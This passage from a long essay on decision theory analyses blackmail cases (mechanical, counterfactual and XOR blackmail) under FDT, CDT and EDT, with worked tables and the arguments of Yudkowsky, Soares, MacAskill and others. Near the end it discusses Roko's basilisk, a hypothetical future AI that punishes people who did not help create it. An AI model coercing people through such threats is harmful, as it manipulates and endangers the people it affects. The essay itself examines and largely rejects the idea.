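With these figures, the condition favours refusing unless the data are worth more than $100 trillion trillion, which is far more money than exists. This figure is reliable only if the extortionist is certain to try to predict whether the company will pay. Many real extortionists send the same demand to everyone without considering who will pay. These are unresponsive threateners, who make threats whatever the target's policy is. A threatener may even choose to become unresponsive.

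Let u be the share of potential threateners who are unresponsive. A target who would refuse receives threats from all of them. He also receives threats from a fraction e of the others, who are responsive but sometimes misjudge him. His chance of receiving a threat is therefore u + (1 – u)e. Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that payers always receive a threat. The condition for refusing becomes

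```
u + (1 – u)e  <  D/H
```

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a similar kind of weighting. Its version of an FDT agent estimates the probability that its decision is linked to someone else's prediction. It expects the world to respond to its policy with that probability, and otherwise to behave as CDT assumes. The general condition with u does not appear in that paper or in the papers on FDT. The figures in the following table come from applying that condition, and the dollar amounts are the average cost of refusing. Paying costs $1,000 in mechanical blackmail and $100 million in counterfactual blackmail.

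| Unresponsive share (u) | False alarm rate (e) | Chance that a refuser receives a threat | Mechanical blackmail (D/H = 0.001) | Counterfactual blackmail (D/H = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse ($0) | Refuse ($0) |
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% | Refuse ($900) | Refuse ($135,000) |
| 0 | 0.11% | 0.11% | Pay ($1,100) | Refuse ($165,000) |
| 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.14% | Pay ($1,400) | Refuse ($210,000) |
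| 10% | 10% | 19% | Pay ($190,000) | Refuse ($28.5 million) |
| 50% | 10% | 55% | Pay ($550,000) | Refuse ($82.5 million) |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | Pay ($700,000) | Pay ($105 million) |

Mechanical blackmail is a fragile example. With the false alarm rate that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the target should refuse only if no more than about one in 10,000 potential blackmailers is unresponsive. Even if the responsive ones never make a mistake, paying is the better policy when more than 0.1% are unresponsive. In counterfactual blackmail, the agent should refuse unless about two thirds of the potential blackmailers would threaten it whatever its policy, or the others predict very badly.

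The difference comes from the size of the demand compared with the harm. If the demand is two thirds of the harm, refusing saves the target a great deal each time it deters a blackmailer, so it can fail often and still be better than paying. When the demand is only a thousandth of the harm, one executed threat cancels the savings from a thousand successes. FDT therefore supports refusing most strongly when the demand is large relative to the harm, which is also when a follower of CDT has least to gain by paying.

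In the ransomware example, even a tiny share of extortionists who do not predict matters more than a predictor's error rate of one in a trillion trillion. If one in a billion extortionists is unresponsive, the company should pay $100 if its data is worth more than $100 billion. If one in a hundred is, it should pay if the data is worth more than $10,000. With any realistic doubt about the kind of threatener, the accuracy of the best predictors hardly affects whether the company should pay.

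### Ten thousand potential blackmailers

Counting threats makes it easier to see what the condition measures. Suppose there are 10,000 targets, each with one potential blackmailer in the position described in mechanical blackmail. All the blackmailers are responsive, and the false alarm rate is 0.0009. This extends Yudkowsky and Soares's example, using their figures.

| | All targets would pay | All targets would refuse |
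|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 10,000 | 9 |
| Threats executed | 0 | 9 |
| Total loss to targets | $10 million | $9 million |
| Total result for blackmailers | $10 million gained | $9 million lost |

If all 10,000 targets would pay, every blackmailer runs her program, every target sends $1,000, and none of the information comes out. If they would all refuse, 9,991 of them never hear from a blackmailer. The other nine receive a letter because of a false alarm, refuse, and lose $1,000,000 each. The average loss is $900 for refusing and $1,000 for paying, so FDT recommends refusing.

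This is a narrow win, and it depends on counting only the targets' losses. Payments only transfer money, so if everyone pays, the two groups together lose nothing. If everyone refuses, nine targets and nine blackmailers lose $1,000,000 each, a combined loss of $18 million. A target who cared about the blackmailers as much as himself would want to pay. But the targets in these examples care only about their own losses, and FDT doesn't require them to care about anyone else's.

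The result also depends on how bad the targets consider a large loss. Most people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000, which might mean losing their home. Yudkowsky and Soares's use of dollars to measure value allows for this. If losing $1,000,000 is 2,000 times as bad for someone as losing $1,000, then H should be 2,000 times D, and the break-even rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. That person should pay at a false alarm rate of 0.09%. Paying is consistent with FDT, under which an agent chooses the policy with the best average result on his own valuation.

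In counterfactual blackmail, refusing remains the better policy even when it very often leads to a market crash. Suppose 10,000 agents each face a researcher with a virus, and the researchers wrongly expect payment from half of those who would refuse. If all the agents would pay, they lose $1 trillion in total and no virus activates. If they would all refuse, 5,000 viruses activate and the agents lose at least $750 billion. If each crash causes a loss of exactly $150 million, FDT recommends refusing, even though paying would have prevented 5,000 crashes.

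The theory recommends the policy that minimizes the target's expected loss, so the number of executed threats matters only through its effect on that loss. When threateners are responsive, refusing leads to fewer threats than paying, but every threat a refuser receives is carried out. A target whose main aim was to keep threats from being carried out would always pay even very accurate blackmailers, unless he was certain they would never threaten a refuser.

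## XOR blackmail: a letter that brings news and no threat

In XOR blackmail, the person asking for money has no power over the harm, whereas in mechanical and counterfactual blackmail the blackmailer can ruin the target, and paying prevents it. Soares and Fallenstein devised XOR blackmail as an argument against EDT, because an agent that follows EDT pays. Agents that follow CDT or FDT refuse.

### The letter about termites

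In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have infested her house. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. She does not know whether it is true, but a predictor has found out. He is greedy, has a strong reputation for honesty and, in the simplest version, never makes a mistake. He drafts a letter asking her for $1,000, in which he explains that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

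- The rumour is false, and she will pay the $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor then forecasts what she would do if she received the letter and sends it only if the condition holds. She receives it and must decide whether to pay.

XOR is short for "exclusive or". In logic, "A XOR B" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Here A is "the house has termites" and B is "the homeowner would pay". The predictor writes to her when exactly one of them is true.

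| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The house has termites | No letter | Letter |
| The house is sound | Letter | No letter |

The letter makes a demand, D, but attaches no harm, H, to refusing. The predictor did not bring the termites, does not offer to remove them, and will do nothing to a homeowner who keeps her money, so the $1,000,000 loss does not result from her refusal. The case therefore cannot show that anyone should refuse a threat. It is an objection to EDT applied to single acts, because an agent who uses the theory that way will pay for good news.

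### Three ways of reading the letter

A homeowner who follows EDT asks what each act would tell her about her house. She trusts the letter, so if she pays, the house must be sound and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. She would much rather learn that she had paid, so she pays. It may occur to her that, if the house is sound, she could just as well keep the $1,000. But keeping it would be conclusive evidence of termites, so she pays after all. (EDT also favours paying in mechanical blackmail, but there the payment stops a program that would otherwise ruin the target.)

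Under CDT, the state of the house is already settled. If the chance of termites is q, paying has an expected cost of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of q × $1,000,000. Paying is $1,000 worse whatever q is, so she refuses. This relies on her already knowing that payments have no effect on termites. If she tested this by randomly paying or refusing each time she received such a letter, an infallible predictor would foresee each choice, and she would find termites after every refusal and none after any payment.

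A homeowner who follows FDT also refuses, but she treats the letter as depending on her decision procedure. If that procedure outputs "pay" on receiving a letter, the predictor foresees this and writes to her only if the house has no termites. If it outputs "refuse", he writes only if the house has termites. Her policy therefore affects the circumstances in which she gets a letter but never whether she has termites, because, as MIRI explains, the termites are not predicting her or computing her decision function.

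Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a homeowner who refused to pay, and who has both the letter and termites, what would have happened if she had paid. A follower of FDT would answer that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. A follower of CDT would answer that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have lost the $1,000 too. She is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake, as she also does when she considers refusing mechanical blackmail. Here it doesn't affect her choice, because receiving this letter does her no harm.

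Soares and Levinstein do the FDT calculation a little differently. Their homeowner calculates, as CDT would, that paying would leave her $1,001,000 worse off if there are termites, and concludes that refusing is better with or without termites. But if the predictor is infallible, a payer whose house is infested receives no letter, so she pays nothing and loses $1,000,000, as in MIRI's account. Refusing then saves nothing if there are termites and $1,000 if there are none, so it is still the better policy.

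### What each policy costs

Let p be the chance that the house has termites, as the homeowner would estimate it before any letter came. The two policies have these average costs:

```
paying:    p × $1,000,000 + (1 – p) × $1,000
refusing:  p × $1,000,000
```

Paying costs (1 – p) × $1,000 more than refusing and does not prevent termites. To see why it can still look attractive, suppose that 100 of 1,000 homeowners have termites and that every homeowner has her own predictor.

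| | All would pay | All would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 900, all to sound houses | 100, all to infested houses |
| Loss to each homeowner who receives a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss from termites | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total paid to predictors | $900,000 | $0 |
| Total loss | $100.9 million | $100 million |

An evidentialist can point out that homeowners who receive the letter and pay lose far less than those who receive it and refuse. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem defend their choice similarly, by pointing out that they end up rich. But this comparison is between sound houses and infested ones. The predictors created that difference by choosing whom to write to, and paying did not prevent any infestation.

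Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and remark that allowing for a fallible one is a trivial exercise. A payer then loses $1,000 whenever the letter arrives, for whatever reason, and prevents nothing, so refusing is the better policy however accurate the predictor is. Unlike mechanical blackmail, XOR blackmail has no break-even error rate, because refusing cannot cause a loss that paying would have prevented.

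The original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, has the same structure but larger sums. The agent, again an AI that trades shares, has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force him to resign and cost the agent $150 million. An AI researcher who is known for honesty and again predicts the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay, she sends it a message asking for $100 million.

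```
paying:    0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million
refusing:  0.004 × $150 million                        = $0.6 million
```

An agent that follows EDT pays $100 million in 996 cases out of 1,000. In the other four it receives no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. Before the message came, its expected loss from the rumoured scandal was only $600,000, so the researcher gets it to pay about 167 times that amount.

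### The tickle defence and ratification

Critics of EDT used to rely on the case of a smoker who believes that a gene causes both her habit and cancer. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied, in what became known as the tickle defence, that the gene can affect her choice only through something she can notice in herself, such as a craving (the "tickle"). Once she has noticed the craving, she already has whatever evidence it provides about her genes. She learns nothing more about them by lighting a cigarette, so she can follow EDT and smoke.

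Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence works for the smoker. They also think the example is unfair to EDT, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation for her to worry about. They advise philosophers to abandon the example. Soares and Levinstein chose XOR blackmail instead, partly because the tickle defence does not apply to it. Suppose the homeowner knows herself perfectly and knows that she will pay. She can infer that the house is sound, but refusing would still be proof of termites. Her act is connected to the termites by the condition on which the predictor sent the letter, and knowing her own mind does not remove that connection.

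The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different repair, ratification, in which an agent chooses only an act that still looks best on the assumption that it has decided on that act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the homeowner pays even if she knows she is going to pay. If she assumes she has decided to pay, paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing would mean she has termites, so the decision to pay passes the test. If she assumes she has decided to refuse, paying would mean that the house is sound, so the decision to refuse fails.

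This reply depends on the predictor foreseeing what she does as well as what she decides. Suppose instead that he foresees only her decision, and that there is a small chance she will do the opposite by mistake. If she has decided to refuse, the letter tells her that she has termites, and paying by mistake would only cost her another $1,000. If she has decided to pay, the house is sound, and refusing by mistake would save her $1,000. Refusing therefore passes the ratification test and paying fails it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the case as they describe it, since their predictor is infallible about acts, but ratification lets EDT refuse when the predictor foresees only decisions. According to *CDT=EDT?*, EDT often does not do what people claim it does in problems like Newcomb's, and in the cases of most interest it is the same theory as CDT.

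Ratification has drawbacks elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein think attempts to let an agent reconsider partway through its decision have largely failed. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are sceptical of ratification because in some problems no available act passes the test.

### What the agent believes about its own act

Under EDT, the homeowner's choice can also depend on how likely she thinks she is to pay. If she is certain that she will refuse, EDT's formula assigns no value to paying, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but consider it a weak defence of EDT, because someone would have to work out the best act for her and convince her that she was going to choose it. They agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory needing such help cannot be the correct account of rational choice.

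Evidentialists usually reply that nobody should be completely certain of what she will do, because a cosmic ray might always interfere with her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a problem in which an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign of a cosmic ray, and after paying for the check-up she would be $900 worse off. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. An agent who follows CDT or FDT ignores the correlation and takes the $100.

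Unlike the cosmic ray problem, XOR blackmail doesn't require an evidential agent to have a strange opinion of herself. She pays if the predictor is infallible and she has any doubt at all about whether she will pay.

If the predictor is fallible, whether an agent that follows EDT pays also depends on the size of the demand and the prior probability of a scandal. Suppose that the AI researcher in evidential blackmail predicts correctly 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy and whether or not there is a scandal. Out of a million agents that would refuse, 4,000 face a scandal, and 3,960 of them receive the message. Of the 996,000 that don't face a scandal, 9,960 receive it because the researcher wrongly predicts that they would pay. An agent that refuses after receiving the message therefore has a 28% chance of facing a scandal and loses about $43 million on average. This is less than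 the $100 million demanded, so even an EDT agent refuses. An EDT agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

In the termite case, a much less accurate predictor is enough because the demand is tiny compared with the loss. If the chance of termites is also 0.4%, a homeowner who follows EDT pays any predictor who is right more than about 53% of the time. The objection that nobody will meet an accurate enough predictor is therefore fairly strong against the $100 million version but weak against the $1,000 version.

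### Choosing a policy with evidential reasoning

An evidentialist can avoid the problem by applying EDT to whole policies and choosing one before the letter arrives. At that point, learning whether she is someone who pays or someone who refuses would tell her nothing about her house, since payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. A policy of paying only adds (1 – p) × $1,000 to her expected loss, so she adopts the policy of refusing and sticks to it when the letter comes.

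According to this reply, the mistake is to update on the letter and then judge each act by the news it brings. An evidentialist who accepts the reply must also accept its other consequences, such as paying the $100 in counterfactual mugging after losing the coin toss, because before the toss it was good news that she is the kind of person who pays. A follower of CDT can refuse to pay the blackmailer without accepting such consequences.

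Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, describes how an agent can get closer to this view while still updating. As in counterfactual blackmail, the agent cannot tell whether it is real or the predictor's simulation, so it has to reason without knowing its position, which Treutlein calls "more updateless". In evidential blackmail, the researcher has to show the simulated agent the message whether or not there is a scandal. An agent that might be simulated therefore cannot treat the message as proof that the researcher's condition holds, and paying becomes weaker evidence that there is no scandal. How much weaker depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be simulated.

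Other evidentialists defend the theory's approach to news more generally. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) argues that people make better decisions by considering what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. David Lewis made the standard objection in 1981, writing that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news and that its followers behave like ostriches. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed thinks the ostrich comparison would be fair only if EDT favoured manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, and it does not.

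Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think EDT still mismanages the news. They believe XOR blackmail supports this accusation, but they prefer their own example, which needs no exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private and will torture him if it landed tails. He spends two rounds in a cell with a device that flashes a red or a green light. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the device flash red in any later round, and then his captors erase his memory of the round. He is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

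John sees a red light. If he is someone who does not pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, seeing a red light that gives him no new evidence because he paid for it in the first. Or he may have seen a green light in the first round, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance is 50%. Paying therefore lowers his estimate of the chance of torture to somewhere between 50% and 90%, so under EDT he pays, although he cannot affect the coin.

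The calculation depends on a disputed question about how to update beliefs after possible memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one view John learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying does not make him think torture less likely. If the calculation is right, it counts against EDT without relying on infallible predictors. An evidentialist who chose a policy before the coin toss would still keep his dollar, because learning that he pays on seeing red would give him no evidence about how the coin will land.

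## How a threatener's decision can depend on the target's policy

In XOR blackmail, the homeowner's policy has no effect on the termites. In ordinary blackmail, the harm comes from a person who decided to make a threat, and refusing is worthwhile only if that decision depends on what the target would do. The decision could depend on this in at least five ways.

| How the threatener forecasts the target's response | Does the link count under FDT? | Does it count under CDT? |
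|---|---|---|
| She runs the target's code | Yes | Only if the target can still change the code she will run, or might be the simulation |
| She reasons through the target's decision | Yes, as far as her reasoning matches the target's | Only if the target can still change what she will think |
| She uses statistics about similar people | No, unless those people decide as the target does and for the same reasons | No |
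| She looks at the target's past record | Unclear | Yes, for responses that later threateners will learn about |
| She sees a public commitment | Yes | Yes |

### Five kinds of forecast

The clearest case of a threatener's decision depending on the target's policy is when the threatener can run the target's code. In counterfactual blackmail, a researcher who has a copy of the trading agent can feed it a message about the virus and record its answer. The copy and the original compute the same function, so under FDT the researcher's forecast depends on the agent's policy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* notes that game theorists already study a similar case, in which programs can read each other's code before they play. In Tennenholtz's 2004 version, the two programs had to be identical to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs with different code can cooperate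 too.

CDT treats the researcher's simulation as a past event that the agent cannot affect. But an agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation might be causing the forecast. Suppose it considers the two equally likely, cares only about what happens to the original, and expects the other version to pay. Refusing costs nothing if it is the simulation and $150 million if it is the original, an average of $75 million. Paying costs $100 million either way, so even a CDT agent refuses. With the figures from mechanical blackmail, refusing costs $500,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent pays.

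Refusing blackmail because you might be the blackmailer's simulation only makes sense if the simulation cares about the original. Wei Dai discusses a similar case in a comment on William MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A simulated person who cares only about himself has nothing at stake, since the simulation ends once he has chosen. A selfish person who is unsure whether he is simulated should therefore choose as though he were real, and a blackmail victim who reasons this way pays. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and not to one person's place in them. Dai thinks human values plausibly include it.

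A threatener who has no code to read can still think through the target's decision, as Stormy does with Donald's. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a predictor as having a twin of the agent in her mind. Under FDT, her forecast depends on his policy to the extent that the twin reasons as he does. But she must be forecasting what he would do, not just which theory he believes in. If she left every follower of FDT alone without considering whether they would pay, Donald's belief in FDT would protect him either way, so he could pay if she threatened him by mistake. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* likewise concludes that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if the predictor checks only what type of agent it is.

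MacAskill describes a predictor who forecasts choices in Newcomb's problem from statistics, knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A blackmailer might similarly avoid Scots because they tend to refuse to pay. A target's policy does not affect his nationality, so an Englishman who starts refusing will receive just as many of her letters. For the same reason, under both FDT and CDT, a Scot should pay if she threatens him anyway.

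MacAskill considers this a serious problem for FDT because most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithm. He argues that FDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which its supporters wanted to avoid. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied that it is not obvious that an agent should take one box when the predictor's methods are so crude. He also suggested that the prediction might still depend somewhat on the agent's choice. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that it influences how they choose. A Scot who read it and imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine the other readers choosing differently too, although this might not be enough to change the prediction.

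MacAskill treats a forecast based on someone's past behaviour like one based on nationality, but there is a stronger case for counting the forecast from past behaviour. If Donald paid a blackmailer last year for the reasons he is considering now, that payment was the output of the same procedure in a slightly different situation. The forecast counts under FDT only if supposing a different answer now means supposing a different answer then, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for this. Under CDT, last year's payment is beyond his control, but his response to Stormy matters if later blackmailers will find out about it.

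A public commitment influences threateners causally, so it counts under CDT. It also counts under FDT, because causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But threateners are deterred by their belief in the commitment. If kidnappers believe a government's claim that it never pays ransom, the announcement protects its citizens even if the government would secretly pay. Under FDT, the government has a further reason to refuse in secret only if kidnappers can also judge whether it means what it says.

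### Supposing that a function had a different output

Unless the threatener's decision depends causally on the target's policy, the argument for refusing requires the target to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is impossible in the strictest sense. If a decision function returns "refuse" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. They say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

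Ideally, functional decision theory would use an operator called "true", which would take a sentence of logic and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence held. Nobody knows how to define this operator, so "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" takes the agent's diagram as given. The paper describes learning the diagram's dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

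They also conclude that it does not help for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, though this sounds like an ordinary possibility. The predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function giving a different answer wherever anyone had modelled it.

Schwarz has three worries about supposing something mathematically false.

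- Mathematicians do make such suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime, for example, and derive an absurdity. But anything at all follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, then if Donald's procedure said "pay", Stormy would threaten him, and she would also leave him alone.
- The agent's adjusted probabilities would break the rules of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false, while treating the supposition as true. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the maximizing of expected value from simpler principles, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.
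- Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened differently at a particular time. A supposition about what a function returns applies to all times and places. It is unclear whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem should keep its outputs for other problems fixed. If Donald supposes that he would pay $1,000, must he also suppose that he would pay $900, or that he paid last year?

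MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. He concludes that without an account of how to suppose that mathematics is different, FDT is a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have considered: "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem." Some possible agents would choose that act, so the supposition is not mathematically false and can be understood without a new branch of logic. It is enough for most of the blackmail argument. If Donald had been the kind of man who exposes blackmailers, Stormy, who had known him for years, would probably have noticed and left him alone. Schwarz still thinks Donald should pay.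 He also notes that FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it already closely resembles Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and a proposal by David Gauthier.

### Models that are close but not exact

A real threatener's model of the target is never perfect, and critics argue that this leaves FDT without an answer even in simple cases. Suppose Stormy's model of Donald always gives the same answers as he does but reaches them differently. The definitions of the two functions don't settle whether her model would also have returned "pay" if his procedure had, impossibly, done so. The same difficulty arises for a brother who thinks much as Donald does, or for two successive versions of an AI model.

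MacAskill goes further and denies that there is any objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign convention for the sign is also reversed, and different things if it is not. On this view, whether Stormy's thoughts run Donald's algorithm depends on how someone interprets them. Under a very permissive interpretation, some part of the US economy might even run his algorithm, and he would then have to imagine the economy changing along with his decision.

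MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose that a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also leads to money being in the box. Under FDT, this is only a correlation. If an agent observes the process and puts the money there, the correlation seems to become a prediction. Agents who only partly understand what they are doing fall between these two cases. FDT's advice must switch somewhere along this range, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference should matter so much.

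*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice switches and argues that it should. An agent following its version of the theory, which weights each possible link by its probability, looks for processes that match its own decision-making once inputs and outputs are relabelled. It departs from CDT only if acting on a match would improve its expected result. Two calculators, for example, match if every answer on one can be converted into an answer on the other. Nobody has found a useful match between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent ignores that possibility. It tests a possible match by looking for inputs on which the two processes disagree. It checks a claimed predictor with randomized trials, to find out whether she is tracking decisions or something that only accompanies them, such as a gene.

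Under this version, an agent facing Newcomb's problem takes both boxes if the predictor relies on nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person with a good gut feeling. It takes one box if the predictor runs a full simulation. If it becomes able to tell when it is being simulated, it takes one box in the simulation and both in reality. A blackmail target with this ability would refuse in the simulation but pay if the blackmailer threatened it anyway. The agent can use only the matches it finds, so two targets who know different things about the same blackmailer may reasonably respond differently.

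Yudkowsky and Soares answer the problem of inexact models by saying that imperfection weakens the dependence without removing it, and that the target can include the probability of the threatener's mistakes in the calculation. Demski adds that every theory based on expected value has sudden switches. An agent that prefers an option worth 1 to one worth 0.999 may reverse its choice after a tiny change in either value, and a CDT agent unsure about what causes what will switch at some level of confidence. This answers the complaint about a sharp line, but Donald still needs to know how much weight to give Stormy's model. For that, he has to estimate how often her forecast would differ if he were a refuser, which is easier to do from experience with blackmailers than from logic.

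Defenders of FDT also point out that CDT takes a causal diagram as given. Someone has to decide which arrows are causal, and philosophers disagree about what makes an arrow causal. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers.

The comparison gives FDT only limited support. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Judea Pearl has given a compelling account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for the non-causal arrows. Schwarz also denies that CDT requires impossible suppositions, because a follower of CDT who considers paying can suppose without contradiction that her decision procedure returns "pay". Demski at first argued that CDT must eventually face the same problem because physics is mathematics,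 but later withdrew that argument.

Another reply is to avoid impossible suppositions by conditioning. An agent that has not finished deciding does not know what its procedure will return, so it can treat the answer as an ordinary unknown and ask how likely a threat is given each possible answer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of FDT. It needs probabilities for mathematical claims that the agent has not yet worked out. Demski thinks a method called logical induction supplies many of the necessary properties, which would partly answer Schwarz's worry about incoherence. So far, he says, it has produced only something closer to EDT, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not all.

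The evidential version has trouble distinguishing a blackmailer who predicts the target's policy from one who responds to a gene correlated with it, and this was one of the main reasons for inventing FDT. Suppose a blackmailer chooses her victims by a hidden gene that also makes people inclined to pay. A target who conditions on his own policy would take refusing as evidence that he lacks the gene, and might refuse even though this does not deter her. If she chooses by something he already knows about himself, such as his nationality, his policy gives him no further evidence about it and the problem disappears. Most real blackmailers probably choose victims by things the victims know about, such as their money and their secrets. The lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals is therefore a bigger problem for FDT as a general account of rational choice than for the advice to refuse a blackmailer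 who demonstrably forecasts well.

### How well anyone can read a target

Blackmailers rarely have anything like a simulation of their victims. They may know that rich and embarrassed people tend to pay, or that a particular victim has paid before or looks frightened. MacAskill remarks that nobody makes decisions by doing the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT prescribes, because they are far too demanding. People rely on rough rules instead, so a blackmailer may forecast a victim's choice better by studying his habits than by working out what the decision theory he favours implies.

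If someone reads about FDT and resolves to refuse all blackmail but tells nobody, he still has the same nationality, the same record and probably the same expression, so most blackmailers who would have threatened him will still do so. Suppose his resolution shows in his manner and deters one in ten of them. By the condition for refusing, he does better to refuse only if the demand is more than nine tenths of the harm. If it deters none of them, refusing is the worse policy for any demand smaller than the harm.

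The target may also fail to keep a resolution to refuse. Dai doubts that people could make such a commitment binding without technology for modifying their own minds. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also restricts its agents to policies they can carry out. A threatener who knows how often people give in under pressure will discount even a sincere resolution, often correctly.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more optimistic about private commitments. According to the essay, people can bind their later selves by a mental act, much as someone who resolves to get up early may actually do it. A follower of CDT who made such a commitment would have no reason to take into account forecasts made before it, but the essay dismisses these forecasts because nobody has been predicting ordinary people in enough detail for the difference to matter. But if people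 are so hard to predict, a blackmailer is also unlikely to notice a target's silent commitment.

Not announcing a policy does the least harm when the threatener knows the target well. According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the best message an agent can convey to a shrewd predictor is that it will cooperate if she is perceptive enough to see that it will, and not otherwise. The blackmail equivalent is "I will refuse if you can tell that I would, and pay if you can't." Strangers can hardly convey this without speaking, but old friends or business partners sometimes might. Stormy may know Donald well enough for his private policy to affect whether she threatens him, but someone who bought his details from a hacker does not.

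Organisations can be easier to predict than individuals because they have written procedures, employees who know them and a history of earlier responses. A company that instructs its staff never to pay changes what an extortionist can find out. This influence is causal, so a company following CDT would also see the benefit of giving the instruction before an attack. FDT gives a further reason to refuse only if the extortionist can also tell how the managers would decide once the data is encrypted. Software agents are even easier to predict, since anyone with a copy can repeatedly test its response to a threat without the original knowing.

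### Threateners who exist only in the imagination

In the extreme case, the target can only imagine the threatener. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* describes the best-known example, proposed in 2010 by a user called Roko, in which a future AI might punish people who had thought of it but had not helped to create it. In the page's illustration, Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows exactly how his program will work, including that he will do things she dislikes unless she has left him money. If Bob followed CDT, he would see no point in punishing her for a past choice, but under TDT or UDT he might treat his decision as linked to hers, because she has modelled him. Most commenters rejected the argument. Yudkowsky replied that such a threatener would gain a motive to carry out the threat only if people thought about it in sufficient detail, that nobody on Earth knows enough to do so, and that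 it would in any case prefer people to believe the threat without having to use resources to carry it out. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* reports an apparent consensus on LessWrong that this kind of extortion does not work on people, but calls the reasons for it inconclusive. There is a case for ignoring such a threat even without a finished theory of logical counterfactuals. For the threat to work, Alice has to know Bob's program well enough to be confident that he would punish her, and Bob has to know how she would have responded to that knowledge. A human imagining a future AI can only guess what it would do, and can just as easily imagine another AI that punishes the people who gave in.

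## Threateners who ignore the target's policy

The argument for refusing treats the threatener's way of choosing victims as fixed. She either predicts responses and leaves refusers alone or threatens everyone, and the target works out the better policy against her. But a threatener can choose a policy too. If she knows that targets pay people who threaten everyone, she has a reason to threaten everyone too.

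### When both sides choose a policy

In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher with the virus demands $100 million from the trading agent, and a refusal costs each of them $150 million or more. Soares and Fallenstein consider two policies for the agent, always paying and never paying, but only one for the researcher, who releases the virus once she is quite sure of payment. Suppose she could instead release it regardless of what she expects. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with the agent's first and the researcher's second, if she forecasts perfectly and a crash costs each side exactly $150 million.

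| | Researcher threatens only payers | Researcher threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always refuses | 0, 0 | –150, –150 |
| Agent always pays | –100, +100 | –100, +100 |

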